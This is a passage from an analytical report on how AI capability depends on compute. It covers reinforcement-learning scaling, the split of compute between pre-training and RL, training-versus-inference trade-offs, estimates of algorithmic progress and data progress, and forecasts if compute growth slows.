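Computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling $A$ from 0.52 to 0.61, while repeated runs of the same recipe differed by only about 0.02. Larger batches and longer answers (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) also raised the ceiling, but slowed early progress. Other choices, such as how to overlap generating attempts with updating the model, mainly changed the speed of progress. A method that looks better in a short test can therefore do worse in a long run if its ceiling is lower.

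The base model also affects how much RL can achieve. Llama-4 Scout, a larger model, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the smaller model's RL compute and was on course for a much higher performance ceiling. Once the smaller model is close to its own ceiling, more RL of the same kind can't close the gap. The larger model took more compute to pre-train, so a fair comparison has to count both pre-training and RL compute.

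### Fitting both stages together

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, did count both, using chess to keep the experiments affordable. They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then ran RL on puzzles, where an attempt scored only if every move was right. From 36 combinations of pre-training and RL they fitted a joint law:

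$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\left(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

$L$ is the model's prediction error after pre-training, $N$ its number of parameters, $T$ the number of pre-training tokens, and $C_{\text{ref}}$ a fixed reference amount of RL compute. The law is a straight-line approximation to the part of the S-curve well below the ceiling. A lower prediction error $L$ raises the success rate at any given amount of RL, and more pre-training tokens $T$ raise $g$, the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Pre-training and RL are thus complements in the everyday sense when output is the success rate, but a developer with a fixed budget can still trade one against the other.

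Shen and colleagues used the law to estimate how best to split compute between pre-training and RL. RL's best share rose from about 20% for the 50-million-parameter model to 28% for the 680-million-parameter one, each at the smallest budget where that model size was the best choice. In actual training runs of a 20-million-parameter model, the best share rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. The share rises because the base model is too weak at small budgets for RL to improve it much, while further pre-training adds less at large budgets.

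These shares are for single-attempt accuracy. RL barely improved the larger models' chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts, and more pre-training was often a better use of compute by that measure. The best split therefore depends on whether users will take one answer or can check many.

A 1-billion-parameter language model, pre-trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, showed the same pattern. With longer pre-training, it improved faster during RL and performed better afterwards. This check did not identify the best split of compute between pre-training and RL for language models. All these models are also tiny by commercial standards, so the 20 to 28% figure is better evidence that RL deserves a sizeable share of compute than of what that share is at a leading laboratory.

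*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides RL compute into generating attempts, scoring them and updating the model. A larger model uses more compute per token, so the same budget allows fewer attempts or updates. Two laboratories with equal RL budgets can therefore get quite different results.

The rate also depends on what the developer wants the model to do. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. How well their fitted curves predicted later performance varied with the training problems and the test. RL compute can replace pre-training compute in the subjects it covers, but much less completely for a general-purpose model.

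### Thinking longer instead of training longer

In the simplest trade-off between training and inference, a developer can double training compute, halve inference compute and get the same performance. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) attributes this one-for-one trade-off to Villalobos and Atkinson's (2023) model. Snell and colleagues (2024) made the trade-off better known. They found that a smaller model can beat a larger one on difficult reasoning tasks if it uses its inference compute well, according to the review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

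By other estimates, scaling up training compute is more effective than scaling up inference compute. Toby Ord's *How well does RL scale?* (2025) cites Jones (2021) and Epoch AI as finding that a 100-fold increase in training compute is worth about as much as a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute.

The rate matters because a developer pays for training once and for inference at every use. Suppose a company has spent \$100 million on training and expects to spend \$400 million on inference. At the one-for-one rate, it could have doubled its training spending and halved its inference spending, getting the same performance for \$400 million instead of \$500 million. The cheapest plan at that rate splits spending equally between the two. At the rate Ord cites, the cheapest plan puts 60% into training. A model with many users should therefore get more training and use less inference compute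 per question than a model that will answer a few very valuable questions.

The trade fails in two main situations. The first is when the smaller model almost never succeeds, because the number of attempts needed rises quickly as the success rate falls, as it does in RL. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026), a critical review, notes that the results favouring smaller models depend on those models already having useful success rates, and warns against treating mathematics results as a general conversion factor.

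The second is when nobody can tell which answer is right. Developers then often take the most common of many answers. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the most common of 1,000 attempts is almost always wrong, so more inference compute makes the result worse. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) similarly finds, in a simplified mathematical model, that drawing more answers beats more training only if the judge that picks among them is good and the task is easy enough. The advantage shrinks as tasks get harder.

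Training also changes how much a model gains from inference. In the solvable model of *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026), training increases the benefit of each further attempt until that benefit levels off, so a developer that ignores this effect will use too little compute for training. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) also considers model size. If a model will make many attempts at each question, it is better to use a small model, which needs less compute per attempt, and pre-train it on far more data than would be best if only training compute mattered. However, Springer and colleagues found that very long pre-training can make a small model harder to fine-tune.

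### Post-training gains as equivalent training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys techniques applied after the initial training, such as fine-tuning a model to use tools or choosing the best of several answers. For each technique, it estimates how much more training compute would have produced the same benchmark gain. Most were equivalent to increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some to increasing it more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

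Reasoning models came later and seem to have brought a gain of similar size. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new RL methods reduce the pre-training compute needed roughly tenfold, but warns that the data are limited and the figure varies with the benchmark.

These equivalents are easy to misuse. A technique may be equivalent to ten times the training compute in mathematics but add very little in translation. Two techniques that are each equivalent to five times the compute won't necessarily be equivalent to twenty-five times when combined, because they may fix the same mistakes. A gain that took few resources to achieve also won't necessarily be repeatable.

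### A cheap gain that runs out

A hypothetical example shows why the first gains from RL can be so cheap. Suppose capability is

$$P^{0.7} \times R^{0.3},$$

where $P$ is pre-training compute and $R$ is RL compute. A developer starts with 99 units of the first and 1 of the second.

| Pre-training | RL | Total compute | Capability (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 108 | 1 | 109 | 1.06 |
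| 99 | 10 | 109 | 2.0 |
| 99 | 42 | 141 | 3.1 |
| 99 | 424 | 523 | 6.1 |
| 366 | 157 | 523 | 11.4 |

Adding nine units of RL doubles capability, while adding nine units of pre-training raises it by about 6%. RL has the larger effect despite its smaller exponent because nine more units increase RL tenfold but pre-training by only 9%. At the start, one more unit of RL raises capability about 42 times as much as one more unit of pre-training.

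That advantage shrinks as RL grows and disappears when RL reaches 42 units, or 30% of the total. By then, capability has tripled for 41% more compute. Another tenfold increase in RL alone doubles capability again but multiplies total compute by 3.7. If the developer had split that same total 70:30 between pre-training and RL, capability would have risen 3.7-fold.

The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of one. If the elasticity is instead 0.5, and 70:30 is still the right split at 141 units, ten times as much RL raises capability by a factor of only 1.4, and no amount of RL can raise it by a factor of more than 1.43. With an elasticity of 2, ten times as much RL raises capability by a factor of 2.7. In all three cases, growing RL alone gives less than the 3.7-fold gain from growing both stages, but the size of the shortfall depends heavily on the elasticity, which nobody has measured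 at the scale of leading models.

### Ord's case that RL is inefficient

Ord starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both plot scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, against the logarithm of compute. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to about 80%. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%, about half the slope. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the RL compute. OpenAI's chart for the next model, o3, roughly fits this, with scores rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

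Ord then combines this with the exchange rate between pre-training and inference compute. If 100 times the pre-training compute is worth 1,000 times the inference compute, and RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference does, then 100 times the pre-training compute is worth 1,000,000 times the RL compute. Pre-training compute grew about a hundredfold from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Ord concludes that RL alone can't deliver another jump of that size, because it would need an impossible amount of compute. RL's early gains added little to total training compute only because RL started from almost nothing. When RL compute is 1% of pre-training compute, increasing it tenfold adds about 9% to the total, but once the two are equal, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

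Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data are too limited to support such a strong conclusion. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, and Ord had to estimate slopes from a handful of points. The slope also depends on the method. The best recipe in Khatri and colleagues' experiments had more than twice the slope of GRPO, though at much smaller scale. Ord's figure corresponds to a steepness of about $B=0.3$ in their formula, assuming scores can range from 0 to 100%, while their best recipe had a $B$ of about 2. Their test problems closely resembled the training problems, which probably explains part of the difference.

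Ord links the poor scaling to how little a model learns from each RL attempt compared with predicting text. A commenter on his post objected that a constant disadvantage would shift the curve to the right without flattening it. The curve flattens only if RL becomes less informative as training goes on, for example because the attempts grow longer.

Even if Ord's rate is right, it is less damaging to RL than it sounds. Suppose that the score depends on a weighted sum of the logarithms of pre-training and RL compute, as the logarithm of capability does in the hypothetical example. If a millionfold increase in RL equals a hundredfold increase in pre-training, RL's weight is a third of pre-training's, so the best split gives it a quarter of training compute. That is close to the 30% in the example. A jump equivalent to 100 times the pre-training would then take:

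- 100 times the compute if only pre-training grows;
- 1,000,000 times if only RL grows;
- about 32 times if both grow together.

The millionfold figure applies when pre-training stays fixed. It is a strong argument against relying on RL alone, but not against a sizeable RL budget. Epoch AI's account of GPT-5 uses a much more favourable rate, at which tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. If that rate held at every scale, a developer that can expand both stages should devote at least half of its training compute to post-training, compared with a quarter at the rate behind the millionfold figure.

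Ord's other main claim is that, for answers of a given length, RL improved the first reasoning models only modestly. He attributes most of the gain to answers about 30 times as long, which RL had taught the models to use well, and users have to pay for the extra length every time. One commenter on his post asks whether the model behind Grok 4, xAI's 2025 reasoning model, could match the finished system without RL if it had 100 times the inference compute. Presumably it could not. Ord agrees that RL makes the longer answers useful, so the disagreement is partly about how to divide the gain between the two inputs. For example, if RL alone adds 5 points, longer answers alone add 5, and both together add 50, then 40 of those points come from the combination and can't be assigned to either input alone.

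The cost to users also falls. Epoch AI reports that scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took OpenAI's o4-mini about 43 million tokens in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's price per token is higher, so the cost fell roughly threefold in eight months. More broadly, Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold per year, although part of this trend comes from small, cheap models whose benchmark scores may overstate their ability. At tenfold a year, a task that first costs \$50,000 costs \$500 two years later. This helps anyone who can wait, but it does less for a company that wants the best available performance today, because that company still has to pay for the long answers.

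### A one-time boost or a lasting source of progress

Between about 2025 and 2027, RL is growing from a small part of training compute to a large one. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on the forum LessWrong, thinks this will mostly give capabilities a one-time boost. In *Slowdown After 2028*, he points to signs that current reasoning training mostly brings out what the base model could already do. He also expects growth in training compute to slow after about 2029, unless AI has become an enormous commercial success by then.

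The hypothetical example supports his view that the extra speed is temporary. Suppose that total training compute quadruples every year and that the developer moves from a 99:1 split to 70:30 during one of those years. The new split alone multiplies capability by about 2.2, so capability rises 8.7-fold that year and fourfold in every later year. The developer keeps the boost, which is worth about seven months of ordinary progress.

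RL still contributes after that point. If the developer held RL compute fixed and quadrupled only pre-training compute each year, capability would grow 2.6-fold a year instead of fourfold. If it held pre-training compute fixed and quadrupled RL compute, capability would grow 1.5-fold a year. Growth in RL compute can thus give progress a one-time boost and then permanently help sustain its normal rate, provided that pre-training compute keeps growing too.

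How much of the boost is left depends on RL's current share of compute, which outsiders can only estimate roughly. Khatri and colleagues put the RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model, at 3.75% of its pre-training compute. A chart from xAI's Grok 4 launch in July 2025 suggested that the model's RL compute was about equal to its pre-training compute. If the right share is a quarter, xAI had already passed it. Ord thought in October 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached equality. Redwood Research guessed that o3's RL used as much compute as GPT-4's entire pre-training, which would put OpenAI further along than Ord thought.

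RL compute can also catch up quickly. Epoch AI cites an estimate that compute for reasoning training is growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, RL compute in the example would grow from 1 unit to 42 in under seven months, which is consistent with Epoch AI's view in September 2025 that such growth could last little more than a year.

Better methods and better practice tasks could still make RL more productive after its share of compute has settled. Redwood Research's 2025 essay *Trust me bro* calculates that a developer could buy a million practice tasks for \$1 billion, at \$1,000 each, but argues against expecting a sudden jump from better tasks, because companies have been improving them all along and past progress already includes the benefit. This seems right as a default, so RL could improve for years and still only keep progress on its existing trend.

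If pre-training can't keep growing, the unfavourable figures for RL alone apply. Nesov expects natural text to run out at about the same time as the money for larger training runs, while Ord believes pre-training has already stalled.

### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

The main evidence for a stall is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 after a very large pre-training run. Epoch AI thinks it very likely that GPT-5, released that August, used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before.

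Epoch AI uses round numbers to illustrate how post-training can replace pre-training compute. If GPT-4.5 took \$200 million of pre-training and \$2 million of post-training, the new reasoning methods could give the same performance with the same \$2 million of post-training and only \$20 million of pre-training. OpenAI could therefore beat GPT-4.5 on tasks such as coding with a much smaller training run.

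Those figures start from the same 99:1 split as the hypothetical example, but moving money between the stages can't produce the saving. In the example, cutting pre-training tenfold reduces capability to a fifth of its original level. To restore it with the same RL budget, each dollar of RL would have to achieve what about $215 did before. On Epoch AI's account, then, GPT-5 was possible mainly because post-training methods had improved a great deal. OpenAI also had good reason to spend more on these better methods.

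According to Epoch AI, OpenAI did not apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because it lacked the time, experimental compute and training tasks. RL on a larger model is slower and more expensive to test, and rivals were catching up. Post-training did replace pre-training in GPT-5, but these shortages limited how far OpenAI could take the substitution. The overall development effort did not shrink either. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about \$5 billion in 2024 to \$9 billion in 2025.

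GPT-4.5 is weak evidence that pre-training had stopped working. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* fits a trend to eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months, so methods had little time to change. GPT-4.5, with about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, scored on or above that trend. In a comment on *How To Update if Pre-Training is Dead*, Nesov adds that GPT-4.5 had no reasoning training and that people were comparing it with newer models that had perhaps a third of its compute. A threefold difference in compute is little evidence of what the 120-fold or larger increase he thought possible by 2028 to 2030 would do.

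It was still a commercial disappointment. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. A tenfold increase in pre-training compute can improve a model as much as the trend predicts and still be a poor investment if a rival gains more from a much cheaper improvement in post-training.

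In September 2025 Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training would soon be too large a share of the total to grow without raising it substantially. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its benchmark scores can't show whether the prediction was right, because better methods or more RL could produce the same scores as a larger pre-training run. Testing the prediction would require estimating the compute used in each stage and deciding how to count a large model used only to generate training data for the released model.

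## Whether better algorithms need more training compute

Researchers infer gains in algorithmic efficiency from the growth in capability that training compute does not explain. One measure of capability is the "time horizon" used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes humans, that AI agents complete with a 50% success rate. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that 1% more training compute lengthens the horizon by about 0.45% if methods stay the same. At that rate, 3.3-fold growth requires effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, to grow about 14-fold a year. If training compute grew fourfold a year, algorithmic efficiency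 must have grown about 3.4-fold.

Whitfill and colleagues' own estimate, based on data from individual models, is that efficiency grew 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 37. The answer is sensitive to the elasticity, which they measured on only two families of models. If the elasticity were 0.6 instead of 0.45, the same growth in the horizon would imply that efficiency grew only 1.8-fold.

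This subtraction relies on the assumption behind effective compute, that a better method is equivalent to multiplying training compute by the same factor at every scale. On a plot of capability against the logarithm of training compute, such a method shifts the line left without changing its slope. A method that makes the line steeper saves a larger share of compute in larger runs, so no single multiplier describes its effect.

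### Why the estimates differ so much

The usual benchmark is a threefold gain each year, from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected test results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters and amount of training data. To capture progress, they replaced the number of parameters $N$ with

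$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{a(Y-Y_0)},$$

where $Y$ is the year of publication, $Y_0$ a reference year and $a$ a constant rate, and they treated data the same way. On this measure, the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

Ho and colleagues let the multiplier depend only on the date, so it is the same for large and small models. They also tried versions in which the slope could differ between designs or change over time. These predicted held-out results almost as well, with an $R^2$ of 0.88 to 0.91, compared with about 0.91 for the main version. The historical record therefore can't show whether better methods shifted the line or made it steeper.

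Epoch AI's essay of February 2026 collects later estimates, including one by Scher (2025) and a second by Ho and colleagues (2025). They are mostly higher:

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), ordinary regression | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
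| Scher (2025), overall guess | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

(The range for the 2024 estimate comes from updated data and is much wider than the one in the original paper.)

Much of the spread in estimates comes from a lack of data. Developers have published little about training compute since 2024, and benchmarks saturate so quickly that few models from different years have similar scores. Fitting a trend to only a few models can give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that rate held for a year, the efficiency gain would be $5^{12}$, or about 244 million-fold.

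The estimates also depend on which compute they count. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. Counting only DistilBERT's compute shows a gain of more than thirtyfold, but a laboratory starting from nothing would have to train both models. The estimates also only partly cover post-training, because little information is public about how much compute it uses.

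Even the middle of the range, a tenfold efficiency gain each year, is hard to reconcile with how models are designed. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate it should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Epoch AI considers two explanations: better data, and methods that help more in larger training runs.

### Taking a modern model apart

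The best evidence for the second explanation comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). They started with a modern transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with only 3.6 million parameters. They then replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same prediction error.

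Most of the newer components helped only a little. A newer way of encoding word order was equivalent to using 1.44 times the compute, a newer optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) to 1.67 times, and a newer activation function to 1.17 times. Moving a normalisation step from after each layer to before it was equivalent to 1.87 times. The choice of learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%.

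The combined gain was much smaller than the product of the separate gains. When the team reverted four components together to approximate the original 2017 transformer, the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient, compared with the 3.55 times expected from the separate results. Gundlach and colleagues compare reverting a single component to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine may perform worse there than in the Model T because the other parts no longer suit it, and such a test exaggerates how much the newer engine contributed.

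The team also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the older type of network it replaced, which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. In this small test, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient. Published estimates suggest another factor of 2 from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, about 3 from better datasets, and 1.6 from better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied together, these four gains come to about 76. Ho and colleagues' estimate implies a gain of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, which leaves a factor of about 290 unaccounted for.

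### Gains that grow with the size of the run

To look for the missing factor, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. Each design's error, minus the part that no model can remove, fell as a power of training compute $T$:

$$L - L_{\min} = a\,T^{-b}.$$

The exponent $b$ was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the 2017-style transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. With these exponents, the multiple of compute that an LSTM needs to match a modern transformer is proportional to

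$$T^{\,0.093/0.067\,-\,1} \approx T^{0.39},$$

where $T$ is the transformer's compute. Every tenfold increase in the size of the run therefore multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4. The same calculation for the two transformers gives an increase of only 11%, so the improvements made since 2017 help small and large runs about equally.

The benefit of dividing compute better between model size and data also depends on scale. OpenAI researchers' early Kaplan scaling laws recommended spending most additional compute on parameters, so a hundredfold increase in compute meant about 29 times the parameters and 3.5 times the data. The later Chinchilla work recommended about ten times each. The two rules give similar results in small runs, but the disadvantage of following the older one grows as runs get larger.

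At the compute that leading models used in 2023, about $1.3\times10^{22}$ operations, the team's extrapolation gives a total gain of 3,360:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing parameters and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else tested or included | 2.6 | 12% |

The shares use logarithms, because the factors multiply.

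The first two rows give the paper's main result, that methods whose benefits depend on scale account for 88% of the gain. Part of that 88% also appears in small runs, where transformers already beat LSTMs. At $10^{16}$ operations, the paper puts total progress at about 20-fold. The remaining factor of 168, or 63% of the total on a log scale, appears only as runs grow. Twentyfold is less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law, the doubling of chip performance every two years, would deliver in a decade. Better algorithms have therefore helped companies with large budgets much more than universities.

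The 3,360 figure is much less certain than the slopes. The team's largest runs used roughly $10^{17}$ operations, so the estimate extrapolates their lines by five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the transformer and LSTM exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the curves still matched to the measured results at $10^{16}$ operations, the total would range from 485 to 35,860. Epoch AI quoted a gain of more than 20,000 at $10^{23}$ operations, based on an earlier version of the paper.

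The LSTM baseline is another weak point. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but hardly anyone did the same for LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might have narrowed the gap. The team ran its final experiments in three days on eight older Nvidia chips and could not search settings at every size. It also ran no experiments on data, and its account stops in 2023, before reasoning models.

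Still, the result raises a problem for any single rate of algorithmic progress, because the rate depends on the baseline. Suppose developers train the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year, using more compute each time. Its efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at twofold. Progress relative to an old baseline can therefore be rapid even without new discoveries.

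### What happens when compute stops

Cunningham and colleagues' extreme formula, $C = \min(A,T)\times T$, is useful for seeing what this implies for capability $C$ when compute stops growing.

| Compute $T$ | Algorithms $A$ | $C = A\times T$ | $C = \min(A,T)\times T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

With compute at 10, raising $A$ from 5 to 10 doubles capability under either formula. Raising it further to 100 adds nothing under the second formula. If compute then grows to 100, capability rises a hundredfold, because the larger training run can also use methods that were already known. If compute grows fourfold a year, that tenfold increase in compute would take about 20 months. Under the second formula, a burst of research by people or AI systems would therefore produce better algorithms immediately,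 but most of the better models would come later, as compute grew.

The formula also shows how growth in compute can be mistaken for algorithmic progress. Suppose researchers already know methods with $A = 1{,}000$ and find no new ones, while compute grows from 10 to 40 to 160 over two years. Capability goes from 100 to 1,600 to 25,600. Someone who estimates efficiency by dividing capability by compute gets 10, 40 and 160, and reports fourfold algorithmic progress each year.

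Real progress is less extreme. GPT-5 very likely needed less training compute than GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI observes that models in general improved over the year before its essay with little growth in training compute.

Cunningham and colleagues nonetheless regard Gundlach and colleagues' experiments as conclusive evidence against the simple product $A\times T$. That seems about right for the move from LSTMs to transformers, unless better-tuned LSTMs would have scaled much better. But the same experiments support the product for changes to transformer components since 2017, because the modern and early versions have nearly parallel scaling lines. It may therefore be that only rare changes in architecture depend strongly on scale, and that most improvements work about equally well at any scale. A fixed stock of chips would then be less of a limit on ordinary refinements, but these refinements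 have been small.

### Whether research would change direction

Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because compute was growing, an alternative reading of the evidence that Cunningham and colleagues raise. A company that expects far more compute next year has little reason to look for methods that work best on a fixed budget, and a laboratory short of compute can't test methods that help only in huge runs. If compute stopped growing, research could turn towards getting more out of the available chips, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists use the term directed technical change for research that shifts with incentives and resources in this way. On this view, the historical record understates what researchers, or AI systems improving themselves on fixed hardware, could achieve.

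Epoch AI's essay is more doubtful. It says that someone might find methods that greatly improve results without more compute, but that this is probably hard, since otherwise somebody would have found them already. The point about incentives only partly answers this, because saving compute has always been worth money. A method that halves the cost of a \$100 million run saves \$50 million whether or not next year's run will be larger.

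Small training runs give some idea of progress at fixed compute. Gundlach and colleagues find a 76-fold gain at small scale over eleven years, or about 1.5-fold a year, which is far below the usual estimates for the field. But few researchers had reason to perfect language models with a few million parameters, which are useless as products. If compute stopped growing at today's frontier, the best-funded laboratories would all be trying to improve runs of the same, very large size, so progress would probably be faster than 1.5-fold a year.

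Under a freeze, researchers could also still test methods at today's full scale, which matters because small tests can understate or overstate a method's benefit. The transformer's advantage looks modest in a small run. Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train GPT-4.5, says that many ideas that look good at small scale do not look good at large scale. Researchers might find many more gains at today's scale, but they could not identify methods that help only in runs ten times larger.

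### How much of the progress is data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) instead attributes most measured progress to better training data, which would explain why progress is so much faster than changes in model design would suggest. He compares two open models, Llama 2 and the newer Qwen3. Llama 2's training data was mostly web pages with very little filtering for quality. Qwen3's also included vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, designed to make it as good as possible on benchmarks. Llama 2 probably retains more obscure web content, such as forum posts from 2008, but benchmarks don't measure this.

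Measured efficiency therefore depends on the choice of test. A developer that wants a model for mathematics and coding gets a real saving from data of this kind, but the saving could be much smaller or even negative on tasks that neither the benchmarks nor the new data cover.

A later experiment supports Millidge's main claim for pre-training. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared improvements in open model recipes, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, with improvements in open datasets. The oldest dataset was OpenWebText, a 2019 collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to. The newest was UltraFineWeb, which covers much more of the web and uses a trained classifier to choose pages that improve models. Data accounted for most of the progress, but Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that work on the models mattered much less. Their experiments were also fairly small,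 and Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that changes in architecture show only part of their value at that scale.

Other measurements of datasets give smaller figures. Gundlach and colleagues cite Li and colleagues (2024), who claim a tenfold efficiency gain for a carefully filtered dataset. In Li and colleagues' tests, however, most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. Even a tenfold gain is only 23% of a 22,000-fold gain on a logarithmic scale, so filtering web pages alone can't explain most of the older estimate. Synthetic data and distillation might explain more, but some of the studies in Epoch AI's collection tried to exclude models trained that way and still found very fast progress.

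The value of data can also depend on the size of the run. OpenWebText contains about 9 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio the Chinchilla work recommends, this is enough for a model with 450 million parameters, or a training run of about $2.4\times10^{19}$ operations. A smaller run gains nothing from a larger collection unless the pages are also better. A run of $10^{22}$ operations would have to repeat OpenWebText many times, so it would benefit greatly from more text. Part of what looks like data progress therefore helps only when training compute also increases.

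If data does drive progress, AI could keep improving after compute stops growing, provided that developers can keep getting better data. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering pre-training text gives a one-time boost, but that developers may be able to keep expanding the supply of post-training data and perhaps automate its production. A forum post that links to Millidge's essay predicts instead that data will run out between 2028 and 2031, and that progress will then slow. Neither forecast has much evidence behind it. Companies publish very little about what they spend on data, and even less about what they get for the money.

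### Forecasts under a compute slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues estimate how much a gradual slowdown in compute would delay progress. They assume that algorithmic efficiency grows in proportion to experimental compute, with no separate role for researchers, and that training and experimental compute grow at the same rate $g$. The growth rate of the time horizon is then

$$g_H = \varepsilon\,(1+r)\,g.$$

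Here $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity of the horizon with respect to training compute, about 0.45. The return to research, $r$, is the long-run growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research effort, and its value of about 0.95 comes from earlier work on OpenAI. If compute quadruples every year, the horizon doubles about every seven months, which matches the trend to 2025. If compute only doubles every year, the horizon takes about 14 months to double.

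Nearly half of that slowdown comes from algorithms. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, compute limits how quickly researchers discover methods, whereas in the $\min(A,T)$ formula it limits how much a developer gains from methods it already has. Their predictions would differ most if a company stopped enlarging its training runs but kept adding chips for experiments. The horizon would keep growing at about half its former rate in Whitfill and colleagues' model, while under the $\min(A,T)$ formula capability would stop rising once the size of the training run became the limiting factor.

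Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, reported in September 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under that projection, AI agents reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend implies. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

A slowdown delays distant milestones the most because more of the progress needed to reach them has to happen after it begins. If growth halves in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 arrives in 2030, but one due in 2033 arrives in 2038.

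The forecast assumes that each 1% increase in compute will keep lengthening the horizon by a constant percentage. To check this, the team compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which used roughly the same methods throughout. A common slope explained 91% of the variation in the horizon within each group of results, or 95% after a correction for how well each model balanced parameters and data. The similar slopes in two families with different methods are also consistent with the nearly parallel lines that Gundlach and colleagues found for early and modern transformers. But the team inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and the lines flatten somewhat at the top. If that flattening is real, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven.

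The main model assumes that researchers play no separate role, which makes little difference if staff growth is ordinary. In a version that includes human researchers, with staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference would be much larger if AI systems took over research and their effective numbers grew many times faster than human staff, a possibility the main model excludes by assumption. The forecast also has no separate term for data, so the delays it predicts are probably too long if companies can keep buying or generating better data while compute growth slows.

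## How chips and training methods shape each other

Whitfill and colleagues, like most forecasters, count compute in arithmetic operations. A chip's other properties determine how many of those operations a developer can use, and each stage of training depends on a different mix of these properties. Doubling only a chip's arithmetic speed can speed up pre-training a lot but RL hardly at all.

### What a chip needs besides speed

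An AI chip keeps a model's weights in memory beside the processor and has to move them to its arithmetic units for every calculation. Four properties matter besides raw speed:

| Property | What it determines | What it limits most |
|---|---|---|
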